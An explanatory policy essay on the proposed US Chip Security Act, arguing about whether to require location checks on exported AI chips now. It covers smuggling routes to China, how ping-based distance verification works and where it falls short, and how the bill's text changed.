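# The argument for requiring location checks on exported AI chips while Western chips still dominate

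## Exported AI chips, smuggling and the case for acting now

Location verification is any method of confirming that a chip is where its exporter or owner says it is. In American politics the term usually refers to a proposal to check the location of every advanced AI chip sold abroad, so that officials can tell when a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia has turned up in China. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. Congress is negotiating the Act as part of the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the defence bill's final text in December 2026.

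One argument for requiring location checks now, called the closing-window argument, is that American chips do most of the world's AI computing today but may not for long, so a check that arrives late could cover little that matters. Critics think the check would itself end the American lead.

### The chips and the controls

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models in data centres. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images in video games. GPUs suit AI because they perform thousands of small calculations at once. The export dispute concerns specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell, not ordinary gaming hardware. Thousands of these specialised chips work together in racks.

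Nvidia sells most of these chips. AMD is a distant rival, and Google designs its own. The group stays small partly because leading chips cost a great deal to design and companies must compete for scarce capacity at a few advanced factories, mostly in Taiwan. Software is at least as important, because programmers have spent nearly two decades writing code for Nvidia's CUDA toolkit, and moving it to another company's hardware is slow and risky. This concentration makes regulation easier, since a rule that binds a handful of companies in California reaches most of the world's supply.

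US export controls require a licence for, or forbid, the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The aims, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), were to keep a technological edge and to restrict military uses of AI. BIS would refuse licences by default, so the requirement worked much like a ban. Nvidia responded with slower chips that fell just under the limits, and BIS tightened the limits a year later. In 2025 it also restricted the H20, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

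The policy loosened in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for some advanced chips with case-by-case review. Exporters qualify for this review if they meet security, testing and production criteria, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* explains. The change made it possible to export the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, though not to state-owned enterprises or the military. The newer Blackwell and the forthcoming Rubin stayed off limits, according to GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper in favour of the bill from a company that sells location checks. The first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China came at a House hearing in July, Legis1 reported.

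Exporters already needed a licence to ship chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies took delivery. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the requirement to chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually prone to diversion. US-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if they file reports.

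### How diversion works

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a country or buyer that is not allowed to have it. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country, often Malaysia, lawfully imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. A shipment can be a handful of GPUs or 10,000, ready to go straight into a data centre.

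Every step before re-export looks like ordinary trade. The exporter can investigate the customer beforehand and find a registered company with a plausible order. By the time anyone asks where the chips went, that company may no longer exist.

Nobody now disputes that AI chips are being smuggled into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, but on 3 December 2026 he told senators that he did believe smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The scale is much less certain, with estimates for 2024 alone ranging from tens of thousands of chips to a million.

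### Why inspection struggles

The Bureau of Industry and Security tracks exported goods mainly through end-use checks, in which an officer visits the buyer. It made 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The previous year's total was just over 1,440. These totals cover all controlled goods, not just AI chips.

Officers posted abroad carried out about 88% of those checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) put their number at 12, across ten cities, and called that "far too few". The bureau then had 585 positions and about 150 criminal investigators. Each field agent carried about 23 cases, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI agents doing similar work.

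Congress increased the enforcement budget for 2026, and the request for 2027 would raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65 and add 290 special agents, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026). Still, David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February that the growing volume and complexity of misuse outpaced the bureau's resources (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*).

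Part of the problem is management. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.79 million shipments for a check, or about one in 10,000. Of the 642 checks it approved over five years, the auditors found 99 still open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Managers learned this from the audit, because the bureau's case system cannot send reminders and someone has to look up each check by hand. The figures show how few shipments are checked even where suspicion is highest, but they cover direct trade with China in goods of all kinds, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone inspects a data centre in Malaysia.

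More inspectors would help only up to a point, because a visit establishes where a chip is on that day, and chips are easy to move. GeoComply cites press allegations that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained chips from data centres in other countries that had already passed inspection, and that someone then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. To catch this, inspectors would have to make frequent, unannounced visits, and they would have more chips to check with every sale.

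A check that runs over the internet should be cheaper to repeat than a physical inspection. In the version most researchers favour, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply, which gives the maximum distance between them. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that this method scales better than physical inspection. It proposes keeping the inspectors and using the electronic check to decide where they should look.

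### The argument in four premises

A weak inspection system is a reason to want location checks at some point, but it doesn't explain the urgency. The closing-window argument is meant to show why they are needed now.

1. Western chips dominate AI computing now, and their share will fall.
2. Only a chip's designer can fit the check, so waiting loses coverage.
3. Knowing where the chips are is worth having.
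4. The costs, including the buyers whom the check drives away, do not outweigh the gain.

Therefore the United States should require the check now.

This four-premise argument is a reconstruction. The premises come from different people, some of whom do not support location checks, so it would be unfair to attribute all four to any one of them.

The case for acting now assumes that Western chips dominate and that their dominance may not last. GeoComply makes the first point, writing that America's position as the main innovator in advanced chips gives it "critical leverage" that it should maintain. Support for the second point comes mostly from analysts with other concerns. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint, though it points to cleverer algorithms and a growing grey market more than to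 Chinese hardware. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that selling H200s to China does not appear to have changed its drive to build its own AI hardware. But the historian Chris Miller told Transformer in 2025 that Blackwell chips were still far better than anything China could make.

The window could also close because of a change in US policy, whatever happens to market share. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in the same article that location checks only make sense while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might not care for much longer. That worry seems reasonable given the H200 decision.

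Premise 2 rests on how the chips work. A chip needs a secret key inside it to send a reply that nobody can forge, and James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's chips already contain one. They still lack the necessary firmware, the low-level software that Nvidia controls. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could implement chip tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March.

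The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), which supports location checks, argues that a firmware update should in principle reach chips already abroad. If so, delay loses less than this premise implies. The main losses would be the chips whose owners refuse the update and any sales that go to Chinese designers in the meantime. The premise also applies only to checks inside the chip, since an inspector needs nothing from Nvidia except perhaps a serial number.

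The least contested of the four claims is that information about where chips are is worth having. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* expects location checks to deter smuggling as well as catch it. CSET agrees that the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

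The engineering looks cheap. Transformer reports IAPS estimates of under a million dollars for the firmware update, plus 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET more cautiously calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Either way, premise 4 depends on how buyers react. The Foundation for American Innovation expects buyers to gain, because a government that can see where chips go will let companies sell them more widely.

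### The opposing argument

Critics can accept that American dominance is temporary and still conclude that requiring location checks now would be a mistake. A foreign buyer cannot see inside a chip, so it has to trust that a location feature reports nothing else and that Washington will not later order it to report more. Chinese officials were already questioning the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, and a law requiring American chips to report their location would give those officials, and Huawei's salesmen, a fact to cite. Buyers who had stayed with American chips for their performance would start paying for an alternative, and their orders would finance a better next generation of it. The American share of the market would then fall faster because of the checks, which would cover fewer and fewer chips.

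Transformer points out that timing a chip's replies requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, but the objection about trust still stands because it depends on what buyers believe and can verify for themselves. The same article describes the risk that the policy would be self-defeating and attributes to Nvidia the fear that lost trust abroad would reduce its market share. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips would preserve global trust in American technology. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* contends that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, in which case the United States would lose trust and gain little in return.

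The case for acting now is that buyers don't yet have an equally good alternative to Western chips, so a location check would drive away fewer of them today than it would later. That may be true of this year's orders, but the check could still encourage a government to spend the next five years building a domestic supplier.

### Denying chips and keeping influence

How much the loss of buyers matters depends on what the location check is for. Supporters tend not to separate two aims, maintaining American leverage and stopping China from weaponising AI. GeoComply, for example, gives both in a single sentence as purposes of export controls.

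One aim is denial, or keeping the chips out of China. Winter-Levy's remark is based on this aim, as is nearly everything that supporters write about smuggling. Under this aim, the check needs to work in the countries that chips pass through on their way to China, and the buyers the United States must keep are the ones in Malaysia or the Gulf. It loses nothing if a Chinese company refuses to buy a Blackwell with a location check, because the rules forbid the sale anyway. A check that hampered smugglers for three years would also have been useful for that time, even if Chinese chips then caught up and made it irrelevant.

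The other aim is lasting influence over how China's computing is governed in the future. IAPS writes that location checks could "unlock new governance mechanisms", and Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes export controls as a tool for shaping the trajectory of frontier AI. Neither phrase is specifically about China. But a future agreement might, for example, limit the largest training runs, and each side would then want to know what hardware the other had. Location checks would help only if China still used large numbers of Western chips and those chips still responded to the checks. If Chinese buyers switched to other chips, this benefit would be lost entirely. According to Tang and Tran, the stated long-term goal of the H200 sales was to keep Chinese companies on American designs, and the policy is not achieving it.

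Influence over what a chip computes also requires more than knowing that the chip is in Shenzhen. It would require some further power, such as a report on the chip's workload or a way to switch it off. The Foundation for American Innovation insists that the Act contains no kill switch and no geofencing, which would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area.

The two aims can conflict, because the better denial works, the fewer Western chips there will be in China through which to exert influence. The closing window also means something different for each. For denial, it depends on how long the best Western chips stay ahead of the best Chinese ones. For influence, it depends on the Western share of all AI chips in use in China, which could collapse while Nvidia still made the best chip in the world.

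## How a chip's location can be checked

To catch smuggled chips, it is enough to check whether each chip is so close to a known place outside China that it cannot be in China, without identifying the building it is in. IAPS treats this as a separate and easier problem than finding a chip that could be anywhere, and some criticism of location checks applies only to the harder problem.

Researchers call the timed-message method ping-based location verification. A ping is a short message that asks another computer to respond.

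### From a delay to a distance

The check has four steps.

1. The trusted computer, known as a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and confirms that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
4. The server turns the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

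The random number has to be new every time. Otherwise someone could record a genuine reply, move the chip, and have an ordinary computer near the server play the reply back. The chip also has to sign its reply, because without the signature any nearby computer could answer in its place.

The last step uses a simple formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the message travelling out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a round trip of 1 millisecond (ms) means the chip is at most 100 km away. The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables don't run straight, routers add delays, and the measured time includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature.

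A safer check would instead assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, because radio and laser links can be faster than fibre. A reply within 1 ms then means the chip is at most 150 km away, and no technology can beat that limit. But more chips that are where their owners say they are would fail to prove it. After experimenting with real ping times, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

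Advanced AI chips have no network connection of their own, which CSIS lists as a practical obstacle. An implementation plan that builds on the IAPS paper works around this by having the ordinary processor in the same server relay the messages while the AI chip signs them. The chip's owner has to let this traffic through the firewall, so the check depends on the owner's cooperation. It gives an owner a way to prove roughly where a chip is, but it cannot locate a chip without the owner's help.

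### A chip in Johor

Suppose the exporter's records place a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a challenge and receives its signed reply 2 ms later. The chip must therefore be within about 200 km of the server, or within 300 km using the more cautious bound.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there could not arrive in under about 26 ms by fibre, or 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, so any reply in under 13 ms, such as the 2 ms one, rules out the whole country.

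The 200 km circle includes Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam as well as Johor, so the check does not prove that the chip is in Johor. An owner could also move the chip between two data centres in Johor without the server detecting the move. More landmark servers would narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

If the reply had taken 30 ms, the circle would have reached 3,000 km and included Shenzhen and most of Southeast Asia. The chip might be in China, or in Johor behind a poor connection. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a technical paper on identifying and locating rented chips, calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a fast reply shows that a chip is near, but a slow one does not show that it is far away.

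In an example IAPS built from measured ping times, a chip in Tokyo responds to a server in Osaka with a one-way delay of 4.665 ms, so it must be within 933 km of the server. That limit is more than twice the true distance but small enough to rule out China. A second chip, in Shanghai, has a delay of 24.24 ms, which places it within 4,848 km of Osaka. IAPS concludes only that this chip could be in China and that someone should investigate.

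### VPNs and artificial delays

According to CSIS, critics consider the method "highly susceptible to spoofing via VPNs, proxies, or artificial delays", especially by a state that controls its own network. A VPN or proxy hides the sender's internet address by routing traffic through another computer, which can fool a website that guesses a visitor's country from that address. It does not help here, because the random number still has to reach the chip in Shenzhen for signing and then come back. A proxy in Singapore would receive the number almost at once, but the signed reply would still take at least 26 ms by fibre.

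Artificial delay fails for the same reason. It can make a chip in Shenzhen look as far away as Brazil, but it can't make the chip look like it is within 200 km of Singapore. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary in favour of the Chip Security Act, makes this argument, noting that attackers can add delay to a signal but not remove it.

The critics' case is stronger against systems that estimate a chip's most likely position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one approach, in which each landmark's past measurements give a map of probable locations and software picks the point that best fits all of them. Such a system treats a long delay as evidence that the chip is far away, so added delay can shift the estimate. An anti-smuggling check needs only a maximum distance, which doesn't have this weakness.

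Avellar raises a different worry, that a private, uncongested fibre line could carry replies faster than ordinary internet traffic and so make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This would matter only if officials set distance limits tighter than physics guarantees, because even a private fibre line cannot get a reply from Shenzhen to Singapore in 2 ms. The IAPS implementation plan does use tighter limits. Its landmark servers ping one another, compare the delays with the known distances, and derive a maximum distance for each delay that fits about 95% of the measurements. This gives smaller circles and confirms more of the chips that are where their owners say they are, but it no longer guarantees that a chip is inside its circle. For Malaysia, the margin is so wide that there seems little reason to give up that guarantee.

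The critics are still right that an owner can always keep a chip's location uncertain by slowing its replies. AI Frontiers points out that the possible area would then be suspiciously large, perhaps the whole globe. A smuggler can evade the check this way if officials ignore chips that fail to prove where they are, but if the owner has to explain every failure, the delay mostly attracts attention.

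These checks rely on the chip's key staying secret and on no one tampering with its firmware. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising chips by tiny manufacturing differences, so that less would depend on the key.

### Precision in practice

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports measurements of rented Nvidia chips made with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. For a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, the nearest device recorded a round trip of 0.79 ms, which by the formula means the chip was at most 79 km away. Combining measurements from 168 devices placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre its provider had named. The measurements also ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tested.

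An older V100 was located less precisely because the nearest usable landmark server was farther away. The tightest bound from any single server was 298 km, and combining the measurements placed the chip within 270 km of its declared site, which again ruled out all 11 false locations. The density of landmark servers therefore matters more than the model of chip.

Another device in the B200 test recorded a reply faster than light could have made the trip from its registered address. The address was presumably wrong, and the researchers discarded the reading. Location checks depend on landmark servers being where their operators say they are, which is one reason IAPS wants them in secure premises and is wary of putting them inside China.

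Nobody in these tests was trying to hide a chip, and the method recognised chips by their timing patterns instead of a signature from a built-in key. The results are good evidence of how precisely a machine can be located over the internet, but they provide little evidence about security. They also come from only a few sites. The IAPS implementation plan cites research that achieved accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar accuracy in the United States with 450. Both regions have dense, well-connected networks. Results would probably be worse in parts of Southeast Asia, where providers may route even domestic traffic through another country.

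### Borders, silent chips and false alarms

A site near the Chinese border leaves very little time for the reply. If a data centre were 30 km from the border with a landmark server next door, the signed reply would have to arrive within 0.3 ms to rule out China, or 0.2 ms on the cautious bound. Network equipment and the signing itself could easily take that long, and a chip could then cross the border without the check detecting it. Taiwan is easier because about 130 km of sea allows roughly 1.3 ms. The B200 result suggests that a check from a nearby server could meet that limit if the chip signs quickly.

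The IAPS implementation plan proposes more landmark servers for such places, or antennas that receive authenticated signals from Galileo, the European satellite navigation system. Without these, inspectors would have to visit. This is a gap in the method, but it doesn't help a smuggler who buys through a shell company in Malaysia, far from any Chinese border.

Data centres kept off the internet for security, known as air-gapped sites, cannot be checked by ping and need another method. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accordingly listed on-site audits, and certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips, as alternatives.

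Chips in storage are a bigger problem, because diversion usually happens before anyone installs them. A ping check cannot detect a chip in a crate, so, as Avellar notes, it would miss the journey between export and installation. It could not distinguish ten thousand chips in a Malaysian warehouse from ten thousand on a ship to China, because neither group would respond. CSIS adds that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a lack of response does not prove diversion.

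A single chip may fail to respond for an innocent reason, but that explanation is less convincing when every chip in a large order fails to respond for months after the buyer should have installed it. Owners also earn nothing from a chip left in a crate, and once a Chinese data centre switches it on, it can only respond slowly or not at all. A lack of response could therefore be a useful lead, provided that somebody keeps a register of who owns which chips and when they should be running. The implementation plan also expects owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of use.

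Avellar suggests random return requests for stored chips. The owner would get a serial number and perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate, which is too little time to fetch it from another country. Data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so removing a few more should not disrupt them much. However, embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

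Slow networks can make compliant chips look suspicious. IAPS found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. By the formula, a chip with a 356 ms round trip could be up to 35,600 km from the landmark server. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow would not rule out any location.

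Repeating the test helps because congestion can only lengthen a delay. The IAPS implementation plan would have each server send about 20 pings and keep the fastest, then repeat the test over hours or days before flagging a chip. One fast reply is enough to clear the chip for the moment. Repetition doesn't help a data centre whose traffic always takes a roundabout route. All its chips may fail together until it has a landmark server on a more direct connection, though investigators would then have one problem to resolve for the whole building rather than thousands.

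### The H100 demonstration and the cost

Engineers have already run a ping check on an Nvidia H100. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a small team of generalist programmers built the demonstration in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software. Transformer reports that it used servers rented from Google Cloud Run. This weakens CSIS's objection that a network of trusted servers does not yet exist and would take extensive international coordination to build. Avellar calls the prototype rudimentary. It shows that the existing chip can support the check, but not how well the method would work with a million chips or uncooperative owners. Nvidia has since developed optional software that estimates which country a chip is in from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Nvidia Develops Location-Tracking Tech to Combat AI Chip Smuggling* (2025).

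Landmark servers are now estimated to cost up to $12.5 million a year, not including firmware, which is much higher than IAPS's original estimate. IAPS estimated in a 2024 paper that the whole system would need a few dozen servers at most and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The paper also gave "extremely tentative" estimates of $1,500 to $3,000 to install each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it.

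The estimate has grown many times over, and it could grow again if border regions need dense coverage or the servers need guards. Even several times $12.5 million would be small compared with the profits of the companies involved. But these figures cover only the technology. CSIS also mentions audits, incident response and coordination between a company's lawyers, engineers and sales staff, and somebody has to investigate the chips that fail the check. With so few export officers abroad, investigating a high rate of false alarms could cost more than the servers.

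### What other mechanisms reveal and control

Arguments about location checks often conflate mechanisms that do different things. For instance, Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists geofencing with GPS and pings as a way to track a chip, but a geofence is a rule about what happens once the chip's location is known.

| Mechanism | What it reveals to others | What it can do to the chip |
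|---|---|---|
| Ping-based check | Which chip replied, and its maximum distance from a server | Nothing |
| GPS | The position that a receiver reports, often to within metres | Nothing |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day, and whatever else the inspector sees | Nothing |
| Random return request | Whether the owner can produce a particular chip quickly | Takes it out of service for a few days |
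| Geofencing | Nothing, unless it also sends reports | Slows or stops it outside a permitted area |
| Kill switch | Nothing | Disables it from afar |
| Workload monitoring | Something about what the chip is computing | Nothing, unless someone adds a control |

GPS is precise, but its signals often fail to get through data-centre walls, and civilian GPS does not authenticate them. IAPS cites researchers who faked a GPS position with about $200 of equipment, and others who used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting them. GPS is therefore much more useful to an owner looking for a lost chip than to an official checking on an owner they suspect.

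Unlike a ping check, an inspector can open crates, count unpowered chips and notice that a building is too small for the order. But replicas can fool an inspector more easily than a ping check. In a 2026 case against three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, described by Avellar, prosecutors allege a scheme to stage non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already on its way to China. A replica could not have signed a random number, so inspectors could guard against this by asking a switched-on chip to sign one while they stand beside it. Avellar rates inspections and ping checks as equally effective and ping checks as much less invasive. This is plausible for chips that are running, though inspections have a long record and ping checks have none in export enforcement.

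Geofences and kill switches can stop a chip from working, whereas a ping check only has the chip send a reply, even if it is in Shenzhen. The check could still supply the location for a geofence, and some supporters have this use in mind. The IAPS implementation plan suggests that chips might eventually throttle or deactivate themselves after failed checks, once the system has proved accurate and secure. AI Frontiers notes that a secure geofence might require more extensive technical changes to the chips. Ping checks and geofences are separate features, but buyers have some reason to worry that the first will lead to the second.

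The design of the ping check partly determines how much it reveals. Tao Burga told AI Frontiers that it would disclose nothing about the customer's work and "not even where exactly the chip is". That holds when the landmark servers are distant, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) observes that a server very close to the chip could locate it quite precisely. The same paper describes a more private arrangement, in which the chip does the timing itself and reports only that it is inside a permitted area. This would suit a wary buyer, but the chip would need stronger physical protection to be trustworthy.

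Workload monitoring would show who is using a chip, which no location check can do. In an example from CSIS, a chip in Singapore might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Its replies to the landmark server would look the same in both cases.

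## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require verification that exported AI chips have not gone to China or another forbidden destination. The first version, from May 2025, required a location check on every chip. The version that the Act's House sponsor wrote for the defence bill in June 2026 would also allow inspections and company statements, so many chips might never need an electronic check.

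### How the text changed

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* dates from 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the House bill of the same name a week later. Huizenga's bill gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. It listed no alternatives and allowed no waiver. It also required licence holders to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with.

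The bill also required Commerce to study further mechanisms, two of which went well beyond location. "Workload verification" would check what a chip is computing, and the other mechanism would "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them. If the Secretary judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, Commerce had to make it compulsory within two years. People who suspect that location checks are a first step towards remote control can cite this version as evidence.

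In July 2025 the House Rules Committee draft softened the bill. It extended the deadline to a year, added the list of alternatives that includes audits and company certifications, and specified that the bill would not require a kill switch. It also required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one, which allows for methods such as inspections that are not built into the chip.

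In August 2025, Huizenga drafted an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025) to attach the Act to that year's defence bill. The Act was still a separate bill when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. In the passage that Rehman quotes from the committee's version, the main requirement no longer mentions location. It is now for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern", which means proving only that a chip is not in China.

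Huizenga's latest version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is dated 28 June and keeps most of the March wording but changes the extent of the requirement. The March version would have required Commerce to mandate verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version would require this only as far as is consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's own report to Congress, so Commerce could limit the mandate by recommending little.

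| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What a covered chip needs | Location verification | Location verification, with audits and certifications accepted | Any accepted way to verify that it has not gone to a forbidden destination |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory | Compulsory | Commerce may require them |
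| Later mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Compulsory | Compulsory | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Yes, with 7 days' notice | Yes, with 30 days' notice |

Nearly every change gave Commerce more discretion, so the June amendment is harder to judge than the original bill. Its effect depends on a rule that Commerce has not written.

### The chips and the timetable

The June text defines the covered chips by their Export Control Classification Numbers, the codes under which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists controlled goods. The main codes are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers built around them. The definition also includes "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items, so a company could not avoid the Act by having its product classified under a new code. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switches and anything its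 maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, even if a buyer uses them in a data centre.

The requirement applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would apparently not cover a chip that is already in Malaysia and stays with its owner, though the Secretary would have a separate power to verify the location of any covered chip that has left the United States. The forbidden destinations, or "destinations of concern", are China and the other countries under an American arms embargo, plus any that the Secretary adds.

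If the President signed the defence bill on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would fall as follows.

| Time after enactment | What Commerce must do | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish a proposed rule | 27 September 2027 |
| One year | Issue the final rule and impose the requirement | 31 December 2027 |
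| Two years, then yearly for three years | Assess possible enhancements | End of 2028 to end of 2031 |

Commerce would start work on the report on the day the Act became law, and would have to consult chip companies, security experts and academics. The report would have to cover the cost of the mechanisms and include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips that have these mechanisms. Looser controls are the main benefit the Act offers foreign buyers, but these would only be recommendations, and Commerce could decide to make none.

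Rehman finds the timetable far too slow and guesses that pressure from the chip industry lengthened it. As Rehman points out, the deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could move faster. It could also be late, since the text sets no penalty for missing a date. Commerce would have only 95 days between the proposed rule and the final one to collect and answer public comments, which is tight for a rule on a new technology.

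The first rule can only use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. A strict reading would rule out any method that became practical during 2027. This limit makes the existing evidence for ping checks more important. Supporters can cite the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's optional software, but a company that wanted to avoid the check could reply that neither proves it is feasible on a large scale.

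### Four ways to comply

The Act's term for an accepted method is a "chip security mechanism". The June text lists four kinds:

1. periodic on-site audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips;
2. periodic attestations, or signed statements, by an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
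3. ping-based location verification using a trusted landmark server;
4. any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The Commerce Department can require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company might only need to attest to the chips in its own data centre in Sweden, while a newly registered company in Johor might have to accept ping checks.

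An attestation counts only if the company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. The July 2025 draft applied this condition to operating the chips, and the June text adds repair and disposal. This is sensible because a dishonest employee could otherwise record a working chip as broken and sell it. However, the condition names only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a trusted foreign organisation would have to prove. A manufacturer that sells servers to a foreign customer and has no further involvement with them could not use attestation.

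The definition does not specify who carries out audits, how often, or whether the owner gets a warning. Rehman objects to the word "periodic", arguing that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, so that the owner cannot prepare. An owner whose chips had been smuggled elsewhere would have to hide their absence, and might try using replica servers like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. However, "periodic" does not exclude surprise visits, and Commerce could require them in its final rule. It would probably also have to accept audits by private firms or exporters, because the bureau has too few officers abroad to do them itself.

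### Failed checks and the register

Ping checks work only if someone follows up on chips that fail them, but the June text makes reporting these failures optional. The final rule "may include" a duty to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, including when there is evidence of tampering. Owners would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

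The May 2025 duty to report was compulsory, but it applied only when a licence holder had credible information that something was wrong, and an exporter that never asked might never have had any. The optional duty is broader because a failure to confirm a chip's location is enough to trigger it, so an owner could not avoid a report by keeping a chip from responding. Supporters of the Act should probably care more about whether Commerce adopts this duty than about which mechanisms it accepts. A long "reasonable time" for confirmation would help honest owners with poor connections, but it would also help a smuggler who needed a few more weeks to move a shipment.

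The Secretary may also keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. To compile it, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. Officials would need this record to interpret a chip's failure to report its location. It would also help auditors, who need a list of serial numbers to compare with the chips in the racks. The May 2025 bill already included this power, which has always been optional.

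### What the Act does not require

Under the June text, the Act may not be read as directing Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or anything that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. The Act also places no duties on companies that only manufacture chips to other companies' designs, such as Taiwan's TSMC.

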